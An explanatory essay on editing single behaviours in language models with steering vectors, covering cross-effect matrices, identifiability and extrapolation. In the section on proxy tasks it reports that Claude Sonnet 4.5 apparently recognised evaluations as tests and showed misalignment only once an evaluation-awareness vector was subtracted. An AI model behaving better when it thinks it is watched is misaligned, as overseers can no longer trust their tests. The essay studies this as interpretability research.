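The equation has no solution if row k is a linear combination of the other rows. For example, if the row for flattery were the sum of the rows for politeness and formality, an edit that left politeness and formality unchanged would leave flattery unchanged too. Otherwise, subtracting from row k its projection onto the span of the other rows leaves a nonzero remainder q that is perpendicular to all of them. Adding q changes only behaviour k and raises it by ‖q‖², so v = q/‖q‖² is a selective edit that raises it by 1. Such an edit exists for every behaviour on the list exactly when the rows are linearly independent.

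A dozen rows in 4,096 dimensions are very unlikely to be linearly dependent by chance, but they would be if the model produced two of the behaviours from a single internal quantity.

The solution isn't unique. As with a single behaviour, adding a vector that R sends to zero gives another edit with the same first-order effects on the listed behaviours. If R has ten independent rows in 4,096 dimensions, these vectors form a 4,086-dimensional space. The resulting edits may affect unlisted behaviours differently. The shortest edit is q/‖q‖².

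Stability depends on the smallest singular value of R, which is the length of the shortest vector one can make by combining the rows with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. It is zero when the rows are dependent, and the shortest selective edit is never longer than 1 divided by it. Length matters because the editor has only an estimate of R, say R + E. If v solves (R + E)v = eₖ, the true effect is

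Rv = eₖ − Ev.

The unwanted change is Ev, which can be as large as the size of the error multiplied by the length of the edit.

### Behaviours with nearly parallel sensitivities

Suppose the row for flattery is (1, 0) and the row for politeness is (0.95, 0.31). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.95. To raise flattery by 1, the editor has to raise the first coordinate by 1, which also raises politeness by 0.95. To cancel that increase, the editor has to lower the second coordinate by 0.95/0.31 = 3.06. The resulting edit, (1, −3.06), is about 3.2 times as long as (1, 0), the edit that would be enough if the row for politeness were (0, 1).

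Suppose the editor has mismeasured one number, and politeness actually responds to the second coordinate at a rate of 0.36. The edit then lowers politeness by 0.15. If the rows were perpendicular, an error of 0.05 in one entry could change politeness by at most 0.05.

Checking the behaviours two at a time can miss this problem. Take the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). Raising the third behaviour by 1 takes an edit of length 1.4 if we protect only one of the other two, but an edit of length 7.1 if we protect both.

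Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix suggests that long lists of behaviours are hard to protect. It covers 67 behaviours but has only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions by a standard measure, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions. Isolating one behaviour by combining their steering vectors would probably require large amounts of several vectors, finely balanced against each other. R itself may be less of a problem, because Ong and colleagues built all their vectors the same way, and other directions might separate the behaviours better.

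Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied a real example close to flattery and politeness in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They wanted a model that could act as a therapist and be warm towards patients without agreeing with everything they said. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the answer that showed the trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
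|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with the new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The first vector lowered warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5. If the effects stayed linear, offsetting the drop would take nearly eight times the warmth vector's normal strength, far beyond the range in which steering vectors usually have a steady effect.

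The new method changes coordinates so that each steering vector becomes an axis. It then sets the activation's position on each axis to a chosen value, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed amount. This recovered some of the warmth, though the model remained much less warm than before. One reason may be that the method separates the directions the editor pushes in, while selectivity depends on the directions the behaviours respond to. Similarly, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that making the vectors for personality traits perpendicular removed their overlap but hardly changed the model's behaviour.

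That paper also found that the overlap depended mainly on which traits the researchers chose. Traits from established personality frameworks had nearly perpendicular vectors, while those from an ad hoc collection did not. Someone who can't edit two behaviours separately might therefore do better by defining them differently.

### Different prompts and larger edits

R describes a single prompt, but we apply the same steering vector to every prompt. Suppose the row for flattery is (1, 0) on every prompt, and the row for politeness is (0, 1) on half the prompts and (0.5, 1) on the other half. A selective edit is (1, 0) for the first half and (1, −0.5) for the second, so no single vector is selective for both halves.

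An editor who averaged the rows would get (0.25, 1) for politeness and choose the edit (1, −0.25). This edit lowers politeness by 0.25 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.25 on the other half. The average change is zero, so measuring only the average would show no side effect, even though the politeness of every reply changed.

Ong and colleagues' test for side effects has this weakness, because it checks whether the average slope across prompts differs from zero. The averages were fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between versions of the matrix rebuilt from two separate sets of prompts. But averages can be stable even if the slopes for individual prompts differ a lot.

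A single vector that was selective on every prompt would have to satisfy a separate set of equations for each prompt. With 67 behaviours and 96 prompts, there would be 6,432 equations, more than the 4,096 numbers the editor can choose. There would normally be no exact solution unless the prompts shared much of their sensitivity. The editor could instead let the edit depend on the prompt, as gated and conditional steering do, but would then need to know how R changes between prompts.

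The condition also holds only for small edits. For a larger one, the change in a score is approximately

r·v + ½vᵀHv,

where r is the score's row in R and H describes how that row changes as the activation moves. Doubling the edit doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Nearly parallel rows therefore cause trouble twice. An edit 3.2 times as long magnifies measurement errors by 3.2, and it can magnify the second term by about ten.

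Ogasawara and colleagues found that as they strengthened a vector for a trait they call power, the trait's score peaked at about half the vector's natural length and then fell. On a test of truthfulness, adding the vectors at full length reduced the share of questions on which the model preferred the truthful answer from 63 to 43.5 percent. When they kept each vector within the range where its effect had been steady, the share fell only to 54 percent. Setting positions on the axes without first changing coordinates raised it to 84 percent.

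### What "unchanged" means

Suppose formality makes a text more polite, so that raising formality by 1 normally raises politeness by 0.5. The law firm from the earlier example wants more formal letters that are exactly as polite as before, so the intended changes in formality and politeness are (1, 0). Another firm might want letters like the ones a more formal person would write. Its editor should let politeness respond, so the intended changes are (1, 0.5). The first firm's edit would not work for the second firm, because it makes the letters less polite than formal letters usually are.

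In the equation, the editor replaces eₖ with the list of intended changes. This list depends on what the edit is for, and the editor can't find it by measuring the model. For the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the list includes the tower's country but not its architect.

The choice of scoring method can determine, without anyone noticing, whether an edit's indirect effects are counted. Each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so an edit that makes the opening of a reply more formal may lead to more polite sentences later, even if it has no direct effect on politeness. Scoring only the next word after a fixed text leaves out this indirect effect, while scoring whole replies includes it, so the measured side effects of the same edit can differ between the two methods.

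Calling a concept "unchanged" also requires a tolerance. The smallest side effect Ong and colleagues could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale, so a pair they counted as unaffected may still have a smaller effect. Anyone who claims that an edit is selective should state the largest acceptable side effect and test whether the true effect is below it.

The remaining difficulty is the list of behaviours itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to do without one. They fix how closely the edited activation x should align with a target direction, then look for the x that minimises

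(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where h is the original activation and both have length 1. If Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all other feature directions f, this expression is the average squared change along those features. Since nobody can list all the features, they calculate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. Changes along directions in which activations are usually large then cost more than changes along quiet ones. In one model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as this cost rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

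A direction that is barely active on ordinary inputs can still control something important. In the owl and acacia experiment in *Behavioral Couplings*, the unsteered model never named the acacia as its favourite tree, so someone using ordinary replies to choose which behaviours to protect would have had no reason to include a preference for acacias. Averages over ordinary activations would probably give that preference little weight too.

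### What an edit is evidence for

In their *Position* paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state three things with every claim. The first is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question. For the flattery edit, it could be the average change in politeness, over a stated population of prompts, when the editor adds a given vector at a given layer and strength. The second is the intervention class, the manipulations the claim covers, such as adding vectors at one layer. The third is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

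Joshi and colleagues give the example of a steering vector that reliably makes replies more polite. The experiment shows that changing the vector's strength changes the outputs, so the vector can be used to control them. It doesn't show that the model represents politeness as that direction, as people often conclude, because the vector may mix several concepts, may be one of many that work, or may rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To support that conclusion, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of text, affect only a limited part of the model's behaviour and combine predictably with other interventions.

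Claims about a single reply require even more assumptions. To say that a reply would have been just as polite with less flattery, one has to specify what stays fixed, including the random choices made while sampling the words. Otherwise the edited reply might differ from the original because of random sampling rather than the edit.

Whether researchers can tell two concepts apart also depends on the tests and data available to them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method can recover only their combination.

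### How much identification does an edit need?

Joshi and colleagues also propose a minimum level of identification for each task: affine for binary classification, blockwise for steering and elementwise for knowledge editing. The proposal is best read as a conjecture, because they say only that steering "may benefit" from blockwise identification and list the weakest sufficient levels for steering and knowledge editing as an open research question.

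The classification part is sound, but the proposal for steering is less convincing. Suppose the editor knows the concepts only up to an affine transformation, h = Ac + b. If the behaviours' sensitivities to the concepts are R, their sensitivities to h are RA⁻¹. A concept change u corresponds to the edit Au, and its effect is

RA⁻¹Au = Ru.

The unknown matrix cancels. An editor who can change h and score the results can measure RA⁻¹ directly and solve for a selective edit without finding A. So blockwise identification isn't necessary when the editor can measure the relevant behaviours. It also isn't sufficient when both behaviours are in the same block.

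Elementwise identification makes more sense as a goal for knowledge editing, because a model stores far too many facts for anyone to measure a row of R for each one. Separately identified coordinates would save most of that work, but the later layers would also have to keep the facts separate. In Mueller and colleagues' sparse autoencoders, features mostly tracked a single concept, yet steering one feature still changed other concepts.

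These levels therefore seem more like substitutes for measurement than minimum requirements for a task. The less an editor knows about how the concepts relate to the activations, the more of R the editor has to measure.

### Predicting an edit's effect without finding the concepts

A theorem by Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, shows that affine identification can be enough even for edits stronger than any the editor has tried. Their model consists of three equations:

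Z = MA + V, X = g(Z) and Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

A stands for actions the experimenter controls, such as the strengths of several steering vectors. The actions shift the hidden variables Z linearly. X is what the experimenter observes, and Y is an outcome such as a politeness score. U and V are noise terms that may depend on each other but not on the actions.

The experimenter wants to predict the average outcome of an action outside the range tried so far. Saengkyongam and colleagues first prove that the relation between past actions and outcomes can't settle this, because two models can agree on every action in the range and disagree beyond it. Now suppose the experimenter also has an encoder that recovers Z up to an affine transformation. The prediction then takes three steps:

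1. Fit the encoder's output as a linear function of the action, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and fitted values.
2. Fit the outcome as a function of the encoder's output plus a function of the residual. The second function corrects for any hidden influence on both V and U.
3. For a new action, use the linear function to predict the encoder's output, add each residual in turn, put the results into the first function from step 2 and average them. A final constant corrects the overall level.

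For example, suppose each unit of steering raises flattery c₁ by 1 and politeness c₂ by 0.5, and the encoder returns h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₁ − c₂. Let the outcome be c₁² and ignore the noise. At a strength of 4, the linear fit predicts h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 2. The fitted outcome function, ((h₁ + h₂)/2)², then gives the correct value of 4² = 16, even if the experimenter doesn't know that (h₁ + h₂)/2 is flattery.

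We can find the encoder itself by assuming that actions have a linear effect. Under further technical conditions, an encoder recovers Z up to an affine transformation exactly when it loses no information about Z and its average output is a linear function of the action. In simulations with up to ten hidden variables, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1. Their method had much smaller errors than a neural network that predicted the outcome from the action alone, and did about as well as a version that used the true hidden variables.

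Saengkyongam and colleagues call direct interventions on hidden variables "inherently ill-defined" and consider only interventions on actions. This suits model editing, because an editor can set the strength of a vector but can't set flattery directly. If politeness is the outcome, their theorem gives conditions under which the editor can predict the effect of a strength that hasn't been tried. But someone still has to score politeness, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any action will change only flattery.

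Two of its assumptions are hard to meet in a language model. First, there must be at least as many independent actions as hidden variables, and text may have thousands of hidden variables. Second, the noise must be able to move the hidden variables to any value, so that the experimenter has already seen outcomes in the region a strong action would reach. Strong steering often produces activations unlike those of any ordinary text, so past outcomes give little guidance about its effects.

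### Is success on a task enough?

Someone who wants a less flattering chatbot might reasonably ask whether this theory is necessary. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should judge methods by their success on "proxy tasks", which are measurable stand-ins for a goal that nobody can test directly. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to that goal.

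The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better. The edit did not require a full account of how the model recognised a test.

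Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed on data unlike their training data. They argue that an analysis of identifiability would have made this failure predictable, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over.

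The steering example supports part of this reply. The 8 percent figure shows how the model would behave outside a test only if the edit was selective, meaning that the vector didn't also make the model more willing to misbehave in some other way. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty. One check would be to apply the vector in situations the model already treats as real, where a selective edit should have little effect.

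The reply doesn't show that researchers need an identifiability theorem to make such checks. Google DeepMind discovered the weakness of the probes by testing them, and its article already recommends testing on different data and looking for ways a proxy could mislead. A theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold, and someone still has to test those assumptions. Joshi and colleagues say they have yet to show that their approach can predict failures.

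Theory is more useful for choosing tests, because it shows which alternatives they must rule out, such as the edit (1, 1, 0) in the earlier three-coordinate example. A developer who has tested the right behaviours on the right kinds of prompt can use the edit on those kinds of prompt without identifying any concepts. Using it on other kinds of prompt requires some reason to expect the same effects.

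### Assumptions and tests

The assumptions an editor needs depend on how they find the edit. An editor who derives a vector or a feature from example texts relies on the first two assumptions in the table, and also on sparsity when using a sparse autoencoder. One who measures R directly relies mainly on the other three. Even examples written to separate two traits may not do so. Ogasawara and colleagues had examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy alone, but some seemed to show both, and very few were warm without being sycophantic.

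| Assumption | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variation: each concept sometimes changes while the others stay fixed | Flattering examples are always more polite too, so the vector contains both | Have raters score both concepts in every example, and check how much of one remains after predicting it from the other |
| Coverage of combinations: every combination of values occurs | Hardly any examples are warm without being sycophantic, as Ogasawara and colleagues found | Count the examples of each combination, write more of the rare ones and test the edit on them |
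| Linearity: effects are proportional to strength, and the effects of separate edits add up | The target behaviour levels off or reverses, or two harmless edits cause a side effect together | Measure every behaviour at several positive and negative strengths, and apply edits together as well as separately |
| Sparsity: only a few concepts are active in a text, or change within a pair | An autoencoder merges concepts that usually occur together, or absorbs one into another | Train several autoencoders from independent starting points, and test their features on texts where only one of the concepts is present |
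| Shared sensitivity: behaviours respond to the edit in the same way on every prompt | Side effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average | Report the spread of effects across prompts, and test on kinds of prompt that played no part in designing the edit |
| A fixed list of protected behaviours: the list includes everything that matters | The edit changes a behaviour that nobody thought to measure, like the preference for acacias in *Behavioral Couplings* | Ask people to describe any differences between edited and unedited replies without giving them a list, then measure what they report |
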